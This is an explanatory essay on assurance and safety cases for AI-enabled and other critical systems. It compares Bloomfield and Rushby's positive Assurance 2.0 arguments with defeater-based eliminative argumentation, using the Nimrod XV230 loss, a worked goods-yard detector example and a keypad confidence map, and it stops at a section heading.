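# Positive and defeater-based assurance arguments for AI-enabled systems, and the human judgement both depend on

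## What an assurance case is and what it asks people to judge

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence and assumptions, that a system has a stated property, such as security or reliability, in a stated use. When the property is safety, it is called a safety case. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the purpose of an assurance case as giving people justifiable confidence that a claim about some critical property is true. They can't be certain, because nobody can test a reactor or an aircraft in every situation it will meet.

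Engineers disagree about how to justify that confidence. Most cases use a positive argument, which is meant to show that the claim is true. In a rival approach, eliminative argumentation, engineers start from the reasons the claim could be false and try to eliminate each one. With either approach, people eventually have to read statements about the real world and decide whether to believe them.

The practice grew out of accidents. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. Other industries followed after the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works and the 1988 destruction of the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people. Later users include rail, road vehicles, medicine and defence (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling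 Safety Cases*). Before 1974, British safety law mostly prescribed fixes for dangers that accidents had already revealed. Regulators could not keep such rules up to date with new technology, as the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains. Under a safety-case regime, the operator must identify the dangers of its own activity and explain why they are under control.

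Some fields still use the older alternative, a fixed list of required activities, and it can work well. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, contains 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and people independent of the developers must check 33 of them. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, knew of no aircraft accident that investigators had traced to a flaw in developing such software, though they had traced some to flawed requirements. But nobody could explain well why the list works, which makes it hard to revise for aircraft that increasingly fly themselves. Rushby hoped that assurance cases would provide that explanation.

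The developer or operator usually writes the case, but several organisations can share responsibility for it. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for their own part. Independent assessors then examine the argument, and a regulator or other authority decides whether to let the system into service, often with limits on its use. Under 2007 guidance from the British Ministry of Defence (MOD), project teams submit the case to the authorities that grant safety certificates. Engineers are then meant to keep the case up to date until the system is retired.

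Developers of the most capable AI models have borrowed the method. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases tend to be arguments for releasing a finished model, with too little attention to earlier design decisions.

### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false, and the top claim is the one the whole case must support. Few top claims can rest directly on an observation, so the people writing the case break them into smaller claims until each of the smallest has supporting evidence, which can be an observation, a measurement, a test result or an analysis. Each move from support to conclusion is an argument step, with a written explanation of why the support is enough. An assumption is a claim that they accept with a written justification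 but no supporting argument.

Some steps hold only under a condition, called a sideclaim. In Hawkins's example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the argument supports it by showing that low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection have been dealt with. This step depends on the sideclaim that those three are the only hazards. The sideclaim is false in the example, because earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions to the material.

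Authors usually draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims appear as goals, and strategies connect them to smaller goals and finally to the evidence. In Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), an argument box sits between each claim and the smaller claims or evidence that support it. Both notations build on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s model of argument already included rebuttals, the exceptions under which a conclusion fails.

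### An invented example: the goods yard

Suppose a company wants a driverless vehicle to move pallets around a goods yard where people also walk. A camera on the vehicle sends images to a pedestrian detector, a machine-learning program trained on labelled photographs to recognise people. A full safety case would also have to cover the brakes, the steering and much else, but this invented fragment covers only the detector.

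- Top claim: in the yard, the detector finds at least 99 of every 100 pedestrians who come within 20 metres of the vehicle.
- Evidence: in a test on 2,000 images, each showing one pedestrian within 20 metres, the detector found 1,990.
- Assumption: the test images resemble what the camera will see in the yard. The written justification is that the team photographed three similar yards over a month.
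- Argument step: a detector that succeeds this often on images like those from the yard will find at least 99 pedestrians in 100 in the yard itself.

The test score is 99.5 per cent. If the images are a fair sample of the yard, there are enough of them that the margin is unlikely to be due to luck.

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim or a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. The yard manager's defeater is the log of a trial drive on which the detector missed 6 of 150 pedestrians. It is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the top claim is false.

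A data engineer notices that 300 of the test images were also in the detector's training data. The detector may have done well on those images only because it was trained on them, so the score of 1,990 may overstate how well it performs on new images. A doubt like this about the quality of the evidence is an undermining defeater.

A software engineer accepts both the score and the assumption but points out that the test ran on an office computer that examined every image, while the smaller computer on the vehicle skips images when it is busy. Every statement in the argument may be true, yet the conclusion does not follow. The objection is an undercutting defeater because it shows that the test is a poor reason to think the detector is good enough in the yard, without showing that the detector falls short there. One response could be to add a sideclaim that the vehicle's computer examines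 every image, and then find evidence for it. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* gives a more general version of the objection: successful tests show that a system works unless the tests missed important conditions.

This vocabulary comes from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. The philosopher John Pollock studied defeasible reasoning, in which new information can force us to withdraw a well-supported conclusion. If a wall looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes that reason without proving that the wall is white. Rushby credits Pollock with defining rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and later writers with defining undermining defeaters.

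Engineers do not apply the labels uniformly. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for a method that keeps a positive argument and tests it with defeaters, "undercutting" covers any case where the evidence is too weak for the confidence required. The label can also depend on which assumptions the authors wrote down. Suppose someone objects that the yard operates at night and every test image shows daylight. Because the authors stated their assumption about resemblance, the objection attacks that assumption directly. If they had left it out, the same objection would undercut the argument step. Rushby did not find the taxonomy very helpful, and wanted tools that gave reviewers systematic ways to raise doubts of any kind.

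### What software can check

An argument is valid when its top claim follows if a reader accepts every step and premise. It is sound when it is valid and people have judged its steps, evidence and assumptions to be good.

Software can check an argument's validity by going through the diagram and confirming that every claim has support, that no chain of support runs in a circle, and that each branch ends in evidence or a recorded assumption. It can also keep track of doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out the Assurance 2.0 rule that an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above it, unsupported. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a logical analysis of this kind that runs on s(CASP), an automated reasoning engine.

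Such a program would pass the goods-yard argument as written, and would still pass it if all 2,000 images came from a sunny shopping street. "The test images resemble the yard" is a statement about the world, and judging it takes someone who knows both the images and the yard. That person might know that low sun blinds the camera on winter afternoons, or that the night shift wears dark overalls. The test result is also a statement about the world, and is true only if someone really ran this test on this version of the detector and counted the misses correctly.

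Rushby makes a similar distinction across system assurance as a whole, which he divides into four claims. The requirements must express what the customer wants, the assumptions must describe the world correctly, the specification must satisfy the requirements, and the implementation must satisfy the specification. For software, the last two claims relate one document to another, so automated proof can partly establish them, although somebody must then justify trusting the proof tool. The first two relate a document to a person's intentions or to the world, and the evidence for them is mostly about how carefully people checked.

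That leaves a good deal for people to judge. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, list the evidence, the assumptions and the written justification for each reasoning step as things that people have to check. To make this checking easier, *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that anyone who records a defeater should also record the premises they used to interpret the evidence, including any belief that the data are representative, so that reviewers can reopen the question if conditions change. A reviewer in the goods yard would then know to look at the photographs again when the company added a night shift, but would still have to judge whether they represented the new conditions.

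### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

The people who make these judgements often hope for a particular answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes, and people who write safety cases usually believe from the start that their system is safe.

The best-known example comes from British military aviation. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the fire to fuel that had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and met a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had produced a safety case for the Nimrod over nearly four years, with the defence company QinetiQ as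 independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In his executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he puts much of the blame on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Because people already assumed the aircraft was safe, they treated writing the case as paperwork.

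The Military Aviation Authority lists some of the errors that remained in the Nimrod safety case. According to the safety case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the zone where the fire later broke out, but that zone had no such system. The safety case described the hot duct as in use only during engine start, when it ran routinely throughout flight to supply extra air conditioning. It gave the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling as one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational aircraft were leaking about once a fortnight. These are premises about the world, and a valid argument could contain all of them. Aircrew and maintainers could have corrected them, but very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew that the safety case existed, as Haddon-Cave (2017) later recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

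The case listed the fire hazard from the duct as number H73. BAE Systems had left it "Open" and "Unclassified", and 40 per cent of all hazards in the case were still open. A person or a simple program checking the document for completeness could have found that gap. The Ministry's project team then filled it by classing the hazard as "Tolerable", which a completeness check would have accepted. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

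Confirmation bias explains only part of this. The Review also blamed rushed work, poor management and years of cuts at the Ministry, and it found that BAE Systems had deliberately hidden from its customer how much it had left open. Still, a shared belief that the aircraft was safe helps explain why such obvious errors went uncorrected in three organisations.

Haddon-Cave thought the fault was common. His list of twelve shortcomings of military safety cases included "self-fulfilling prophesies", in which authors argued that a platform was safe when they should have examined what might make it unsafe. He later gave a similar warning about GSN, where the diagram starts from the goal the authors want to reach. But he recommended that the Ministry keep safety cases, write them in-house and rename them "Risk Cases", and in 2017 he still called them invaluable.

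Others doubted that better practice would be enough. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued, in papers that Hawkins discusses, that safety cases encourage confirmation bias by starting from the presumption of safety. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a case without this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Outside review may not help much either. In the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues that reviewers have the same bias as authors, and prefers prescriptive rules based on historical precedent. This objection is serious where precedents exist, but there are few for a new kind of system such as the detector in the goods yard.

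Defenders of assurance cases respond by making doubt a systematic part of the work. Bloomfield and colleagues regard vigorous, sceptical debate as the best defence, and use defeaters to record it for later assessors. Hawkins wants developers to challenge their own argument each time they extend it, because those who leave this to a reviewer at the end have little reason to think about how they might be wrong. *Assurance 2.0* treats the search for defeaters in an argument like the search for hazards in a machine. On the Nimrod, one of the most useful defeaters would have been easy to find. A member of the aircrew who was shown the sentence about the duct could have pointed out that the duct was hot for the whole flight.

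## The case for a positive argument

Testing alone cannot show that a critical system is safe enough. Aviation regulators expect no catastrophic failures in the entire working life of all aircraft of one type, which means no more than about one in a billion flying hours. If engineers run a system for a thousand hours without failure and know nothing else about it, their best estimate of its chance of getting through another thousand is only about 50 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that meeting the aviation standard this way would take around 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Yet airliners have a good safety record, and engineers can trust them after far less testing because they already have reasons, from the design, to think that critical faults are few or absent.

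Assurance 2.0 requires developers to write down the underlying reasons why a system has its critical properties. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes an assurance case as a way of organising these reasons. The reasons themselves have to come from the design, so developers need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and how to be sure that they have done all this correctly. This is hard when a company reuses an old component and has to work out the reasons afterwards. It may be impossible for machine learning, because a trained model may lack the kind of structure that could provide such reasons.

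Where such an explanation exists, it is useful in ways a list of eliminated doubts may not be. Suppose the goods-yard vehicle has a bumper switch that cuts the motor on contact, and the case includes the explanation that the vehicle depends on this switch whenever the detector misses someone. An engineer reading this knows not to remove the switch to save money, and can work out what would happen in a situation nobody tested.

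Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer showing that a system is safe to showing that it is "not unsafe". They concede that the distinction is not absolute. Nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete, so an argument that goes through the hazards one by one shows only that its authors know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

### A case that an assessor can follow

*Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013) identifies two purposes for an assurance case, reasoning and communication. Developers use the case to explore every aspect of the system. Assessors need to understand why the system is supposed to be safe, follow the argument as a whole, and look closely at a few parts that worry them. They do not rebuild the argument or check every detail. By the time the case is finished, the developers should have resolved every defeater, leaving a positive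 argument and a record of the doubts they have chosen to accept.

Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher, thinks readers may misunderstand a case if they and its writers have different ideas of its purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby are less pessimistic, but they think most arguments are too big to follow and want to move much of the material elsewhere.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example from a tutorial by Michael Holloway of NASA. Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants an assurance case that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's argument is that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. A careful father would also want to know why these are the right four things to check. Answering that would take statistics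 and research on young male drivers, and including them would obscure the argument. They would have specialists write and review this material separately, as a "theory" of safe driving by young men. The argument would cite the theory, which other parents could also use, and the father would only have to decide whether it was credible and whether it applied to Tim.

### The five kinds of step

In most assurance cases, authors can connect claims however they like, so reviewers do not know what to expect. Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of argument step. The examples in the table are invented and extend the goods-yard case.

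| Step | What it does | Example | Sideclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | The detector is good enough for the yard because it finds at least 99 in 100 pedestrians within 20 metres | Finding 99 in 100 is good enough for this yard |
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another | The detector works on the vehicle's computer because it works on the office computer | The vehicle's computer runs the same program and examines every image |
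| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | The detector works whenever people are in the yard because it works on the day shift and on the night shift | Nobody is in the yard outside those shifts |
| Calculation | Works out one quantity from others | The vehicle stops within 13 metres because it travels 4 metres before the brakes act and 9 while braking | Both distances hold for a full load on wet ground |
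| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what it measured | The test log supports the claim that the detector found 1,990 of 2,000 pedestrians | The log comes from a properly run test of the installed version |

Authors usually begin at the top with concretion. They then use substitution to move from claims about the whole system to claims about its components, and finish each branch with evidence. Decomposition and calculation can come anywhere in between.

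Logically, a sideclaim is just one more claim that has to be true before the conclusion follows:

(sideclaim and subclaims) → parent claim

Authors write it separately because it is easy to overlook. "Nobody is in the yard outside those shifts" sounds too obvious to check, but it would be false if a cleaning crew came in at dawn. Having only five kinds of step also helps reviewers prepare their questions. They can ask whether a decomposition is missing a part, or whether the two things in a substitution are alike in the way that matters.

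### Why the steps should be deductive

A step is deductive if its parent claim must be true whenever its subclaims and sideclaim are all true, and inductive if they only make the parent claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want the interior steps (those above the evidence) to be deductive wherever possible. If the subclaims can be true while the parent claim is false, the argument is missing something, which could be a safety flaw.

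Suppose the goods-yard team argues that the detector works in daylight and darkness, and therefore works all year. This argument is inductive, because the detector could fail in fog or snow. To make it deductive, the team would have to add a sideclaim that the daylight and night tests covered all the weather in which the vehicle will operate. The sideclaim may well be false, but a reviewer can now see it and ask for the test records.

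Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Rushby, in *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases*, answers that developers can support the sideclaim that it is complete with evidence about their search: which method they used, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked in the past. He says this is not a trick, and he is right that it is an improvement. The chance of an undiscovered hazard is the same as before, but a possible gap in the reasoning has become a question about evidence that other people can inspect and weigh.

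The result resembles a mathematical proof, but its premises and conclusion are only reasonable or plausible. Philosophers call this approach natural language deductivism. Trudy Govier, who coined the term, meant it as a criticism, because people do not argue like this in ordinary life. Bloomfield and Rushby accept her point about ordinary arguments but have adopted the name anyway, since an assurance case does not have to resemble a debate. They also let the writer of a case keep a step that cannot be made deductive, provided the writer records the gap as an assumption or an accepted risk.

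### What "indefeasible" demands

A finished case should be indefeasible. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines this to mean that no credible new information would change the judgement. Rushby explains the idea with a philosophers' example. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a reason for her belief, but it is true only by luck, and she would lose that reason if someone told her the clock had stopped. The goods-yard team would be in the same position if the detector did find 99 in 100 pedestrians but their only evidence was a test that reused its training images.

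Philosophers who discuss such cases usually want to define knowledge, so they also require the belief to be true. Rushby drops that requirement because only someone who knew everything could check it, which leaves a standard for justification. In practice, people meet this standard when they have searched thoroughly for information that would change their minds and cannot think of any. That is demanding for a team that searches well, but a less imaginative team could believe much sooner that it had met the standard.

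An indefeasible case can still contain doubts. Suppose engineers design a system to survive any two faults, and experience suggests that this is enough for any mission they expect. A third fault is still possible. Their case can be indefeasible if they know this, have estimated the risk, and have deliberately accepted it, but not if they overlooked the third fault or noticed it and did nothing. The standard also gives developers and assessors a rule for when to stop raising doubts, which anyone could otherwise do indefinitely.

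### From what was measured to what it means

The first version of the goods-yard argument went straight from a test score to a conclusion about the yard. In Assurance 2.0, the team would state the evidence and its meaning as two separate claims. The measured claim is that the detector found 1,990 of the 2,000 pedestrians in the test images. The useful claim is that the detector will find at least 99 in 100 pedestrians in the yard. A substitution step connects the two, and the team has to justify it by explaining why performance on the images is a good guide to performance in the yard.

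Bloomfield and Rushby show why the separation matters with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. It had counted bullet holes only on planes that returned from combat, which had 1.73 holes per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. An accurate measured claim would be that the fuselage is where a plane can take the most damage and still return, not that the fuselage needs the armour. Planes with heavy engine damage had mostly not returned, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

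Ordinary test reports can have a similar problem. *Assurance 2.0* gives the example of an analyst who wants to use the claim "Passed N tests" to show that a system is reliable. Almost any system will eventually pass any number of tests if nobody counts the failures. The analyst therefore has to replace this measured claim with the claim that the system passed N tests in succession and that the testers saw no other failures. If the test report does not support the new claim, the analyst cannot use it as evidence of reliability.

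### Weighing the evidence

Assessors also need to judge how strongly the evidence supports the useful claim. They could ask how probable the claim is once they have seen the evidence. But the answer may be high only because they were confident before they looked. For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby recommend confirmation measures, which compare how well the evidence fits the claim with how well it fits the alternatives, or how far it has moved the assessors' confidence. One of these came out of wartime codebreaking by the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. For a claim C and evidence E, Good's measure is

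log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the evidence is irrelevant. If the logarithm is negative, the evidence counts against the claim.

Suppose a system passes a test that it would pass with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.60 if it were false. The ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and its base-10 logarithm is 0.2. If the probability of passing when the claim is false were only 0.05, the ratio would be 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the logarithm about 1.3. A good system is equally likely to pass either test, but passing the second is much better evidence because a bad system would probably fail it.

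The ratio is also the factor by which the evidence should multiply the odds that the claim is true. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent should move to 61 per cent after the first test and 95 per cent after the second. An assessor who starts at 90 per cent should move to 93 per cent after the first test, and could easily attribute that high confidence to the test, although it contributed almost nothing.

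Evidence that seems to fit a claim can even count against it. Good imagined that our world is one of two possible worlds, each with a million birds that are not ravens. The first also has 100 ravens, all black, and the second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. If a bird picked at random from our world is a black raven, that is evidence against the claim that all our ravens are black, because a black raven is about ten times as likely to turn up in the second world, where the claim is false. The likelihood ratio for the claim is therefore about one tenth.

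The same reasoning explains why more of the same evidence soon adds little. Suppose a system has passed so many tests that assessors already give it a 0.98 chance of passing the next one. Another pass can multiply their confidence in the claim by at most 1/0.98, or about 1.02. A different kind of evidence, such as an automated analysis of the program's code, can add more if assessors are less sure of the result beforehand.

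These probabilities are estimates, and in most cases nobody can measure how often a bad system would pass. Bloomfield and Rushby do not insist on numbers, and mainly want assessors to imagine that the claim is false and consider whether they would have seen the same evidence. In the goods yard, an assessor would ask whether a detector that in use misses one pedestrian in twenty could still have scored 1,990 on the test images. It probably could if the photographs were all taken in good light.

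Psychologists have given reasons to doubt that people can make such estimates well. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned for social justice as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a newer explanation, that people were judging how strongly the description supported each answer. They conclude that weighing evidence comes naturally to us. But nothing in the description suggests that Linda works in a bank, and they agree that an assessor should reject the combined claim for that reason. An assessor who relies on natural ability could therefore accept a claim when the evidence supports only half of it.

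### What people still have to decide

Once software has checked that an argument is valid, people still have to make the following decisions.

- Whether each written justification holds. For an interior step, they must judge whether the subclaims and sideclaim really imply the parent claim. If the step relies on a separate theory, they must also judge whether the theory is credible and applies to this system.
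- Whether the evidence discriminates. A test that a bad system would also pass is weak support, however carefully the team ran it.
- Whether each assumption is credible. The written justification is all that an assessor has to go on.
- Whether each residual risk is tolerable. People estimate how likely the doubt is to matter and how bad the result could be. They must also consider the total, because ten small risks of one kind may be acceptable when 100 are not.

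Clarissa, a prototype tool for building Assurance 2.0 cases, accepts people's judgements without checking them. It treats a claim as true once someone labels it an assumption, and ignores a defeater once someone labels it a residual risk. It also treats every argument step as sound until someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby chose this default over a box for reviewers to tick because a defeater records why someone disagrees. The drawback is that a step nobody has read looks the same as one several experts have checked.

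### The objection that authors will find what they are looking for

The main objection to positive arguments is that if people who want the system to be safe make all these decisions, they may simply decide that it is. Confirmation bias could lead them to accept a sideclaim because it sounds obvious, or to guess that a bad system would surely have failed the test.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that several layers of checking can correct for this. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually see a case only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. *Assurance 2.0* therefore builds checks into the writing. Authors who have to make a step deductive must look for what is missing from it, and those who use Good's measure must consider what they would expect to see if they were wrong. They also record defeaters as they go. A separate team can be told to write a countercase, which argues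 that the top claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. At the end, the assessor writes a "sentencing statement" that gives a decision and the reasons for it, including what evidence could have disproved the claim. Challenges can continue after release, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends a way to investigate new threats quickly, starting with the most significant.

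Biased authors can get round some of this by raising trivial doubts, dismissing them all, and producing a case that appears to have survived a severe examination. *Defeater Cards* calls such doubts "confidence-inflating" and proposes that authors record how serious each defeater is and why they included or dismissed it, so that reviewers can check their reasoning. A count of resolved defeaters is too easy to manipulate. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead judge a search for defeaters as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the quality of the method and the diligence of the people who used it.

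It is less clear how well recorded challenge corrects for bias in practice. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that using defeaters to organise and record reviews was new, and that its practical side needed further evaluation. The layers also have to be independent of each other. The Nimrod safety case passed through three organisations that all believed the aircraft was safe. Bloomfield and Rushby blame the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 Max on a manufacturer that was not following established safety requirements and on weak oversight by a possibly captured regulator. They conclude that their methods cannot work without a genuine safety culture.

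## The case for arguing by eliminating doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby build an argument that a claim is true and then use doubts to test it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted the argument itself to consist of eliminating doubts. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), they began with a simple case that a system is safe because its engineers have removed hazards A and B, and asked how confident a reader should be and why. They answered that confidence is justified only to the extent that someone has identified reasons to doubt the claim and eliminated them. They later named the method eliminative argumentation.

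They separate the justification for a claim from the justification for believing it. In the goods yard, the test score of 99.5 per cent supports the claim about the detector but does not show what could still be wrong. A reader could learn that from a list of the doubts the team considered, with the evidence that removed each one.

The method is also meant to counter confirmation bias. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) cites the Nimrod as an example of what can happen when people set out to prove directly that a system is safe. Engineers who have to write down how each claim could be false must at least consider that it might be. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, values the method because it lets engineers doubt the structure of an argument as well as its evidence.

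### From Bacon to Cohen

The idea goes back to the scientific method Francis Bacon proposed in 1620. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces its later history. In Bacon's method, a scientist studying heat would list cases where heat is present, such as sunlight and lightning, similar cases where it is absent, and cases where it varies in degree. An explanation has to fit all three lists. Bacon had a low opinion of people who collected only cases that agreed with their theory, because a single counterexample can refute it. He thought support for a theory grew with the number of relevantly different circumstances in which it had held, but he never explained how to measure that support.

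The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed a measure in the 1970s. One of his examples was von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Bees returned to a transparent source of sugar on a piece of blue cardboard, but they might have been recognising the cardboard by its shape or smell. Repeating the same experiment a hundred times would not have ruled out these explanations, so von Frisch varied the shape, the smell and other features.

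In Cohen's scheme, scientists list the variables that have overturned hypotheses in their field, starting with the most dangerous. The first test varies the first variable, the next varies the first two, and so on. A hypothesis that passes the first i of n tests has a "Baconian probability" of i|n. Each test includes all the earlier ones, so a higher-ranked hypothesis has survived everything a lower-ranked one has, and more. Repeating a test can lower a hypothesis's rank, if the earlier pass turns out to have been a mistake, but can never raise it.

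Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein kept Cohen's notation and replaced his experimental variables with defeaters. They did not keep his ordering.

### What a passed test is worth

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein write in their 2013 paper *Eliminative Induction* that a successful test result is "by itself, meaningless". It becomes meaningful when someone says which doubt it removes.

Their 2012 report illustrates this with a program made of four blocks of instructions. The program always runs block 1, then either block 2 or block 3, then block 4. The claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. This claim could be false in four ways, one for each block. One successful test through blocks 1, 2 and 4 eliminates three of them. Another test by the same route eliminates nothing more, so it is irrelevant to the claim, and the engineers would do better to run block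 3.

Goodenough and colleagues compare this with an ordinary probability. Suppose one block in a thousand contains such an error. The chance that the program has none is then 99.6 per cent before any testing and 99.9 per cent after the first test. They think this small increase does little to explain why the test should make anyone more confident, whereas "three of four doubts removed" does. They are right that the list of doubts is a better guide to what to test next. But someone deciding whether to use the program would also want to know that the remaining risk is one in a thousand, which the list does not show.

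The same reasoning applies to very large numbers of tests. If a run of 15,000 successful tests eliminates a doubt about the failure rate, another 15,000 add nothing. The extra tests would help only if the team claimed a lower failure rate and addressed the doubts about that claim. In the goods yard, no number of extra daylight photographs would remove the doubt about night work.

Good's measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, leads to a similar conclusion about repeated tests. But an assessor can use it by considering only in general terms that the claim might be false, whereas eliminative argumentation requires them to identify a specific way the claim could be false.

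Even a mathematical proof leaves room for doubt when it is applied to a physical object. *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) gives the example of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4. Pythagoras' theorem proves that the third side is 5, but the measurements of a physical triangle could be slightly wrong. If the short sides are accurate to within 0.02 and the angle to within one degree, each with 99 per cent confidence, Goodenough and Weinstock calculate only 66 per cent confidence that the third side is within 0.02 of 5.

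In a more realistic example, engineers prove that an unauthorised user cannot start an engine. Their proof is about a model of the authentication protocol, and it leaves several doubts. The proof may contain a bug, the model may not match the real protocol, or the theorem may not express what the engineers meant. One suggested way to reduce the doubt about the model is to show that a tool derived it from the actual code.

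### The procedure

Engineers using the method draw a diagram called a confidence map. They start with the top claim and work downwards, looking for the three types of defeater.

- For each claim, they look for counterexamples.
- For each piece of evidence, they look for reasons it may be bad.
- For each inference, they write down the general rule that connects the support to the conclusion. They then look for conditions under which the rule would fail even if the support were true.

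*Eliminative Induction* recommends identifying the doubts before thinking about how to remove them. The team then looks for the evidence it needs to remove those doubts, instead of finding a use for whatever evidence it already has.

Suppose a team runs a tool that examines a program's code for errors without executing it, and the tool finds none. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough lists reasons this evidence could be bad. The tool may be unable to detect some errors, the team may have used it incorrectly or left out some of the code, or a person checking its warnings may have dismissed a real error. Checking how the team did the analysis can answer all of these doubts. But even if the analysis was perfect, finding no errors of this kind does not establish that the system is reliable. Such tools do not find mistakes in the requirements, for example, so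 removing that doubt takes a different kind of evidence.

The team divides general doubts into more specific ones until it can answer each one with evidence or argument. It stops dividing a branch when a claim or defeater seems so obvious that no further doubt is credible.

Sometimes the evidence confirms a doubt, such as that a system fails at low temperatures. According to the 2012 report, the team can then fix the system or narrow the claim to say that the system works above freezing. Goodenough later added that the team can also keep the claim but with less confidence, for instance by "uneliminating" a defeater it had considered closed.

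### The keypad example

The main example in *Eliminative Induction* is a medical device with a keypad for entering settings. The claim is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad's design. Three design faults could make this false: users might press two keys at once by accident, different users might interpret the markings differently, or a single press might register twice (known as bounce). The argument also depends on the rule that if the designers have dealt with all the faults they identified, they have dealt with the errors, which fails if they missed a fault.

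The paper follows one branch further, the claim that the keypad markings are unambiguous. A conventional assurance case would support this claim with a design review that found no ambiguities and logs of people using the keypad that show no errors, and would stop there.

The confidence map starts with two ways the claim could be false. An analysis of the design could reveal ambiguities, or users could make mistakes because of them. The review addresses the first doubt and the logs address the second. The map then lists what could be wrong with each answer, which adds six more defeaters.

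| Evidence | Defeater | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | The reviewers looked at a design that is no longer current | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Design review | The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| User logs | Someone recorded the logs inaccurately | Undermining | Eliminated |
| User logs | There were too few trials to meet every situation that exposes an ambiguity | Undercutting | Eliminated |
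| User logs | The users were not typical | Undercutting | Remains |
| User logs | The conditions of use were not typical | Undercutting | Remains |

This branch of the map contains eight defeaters, but only these six count towards the score. The other two are the general doubts above them, which the team resolves by answering the six specific ones. The team has eliminated four of the six, so its confidence that the markings are unambiguous is 4|6, read as "four out of six".

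The two remaining defeaters are the useful result, because they show how the tests could have missed errors. If engineers tested the keypad on each other in a bright office, the logs might show no errors even though a tired nurse on a dark ward could misread it. The conventional case cites the same logs without raising this possibility. The confidence map shows that the team should test the keypad with more typical users, in more typical conditions, or explain why it does not need to.

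### Why 4|6 is neither a fraction nor a probability

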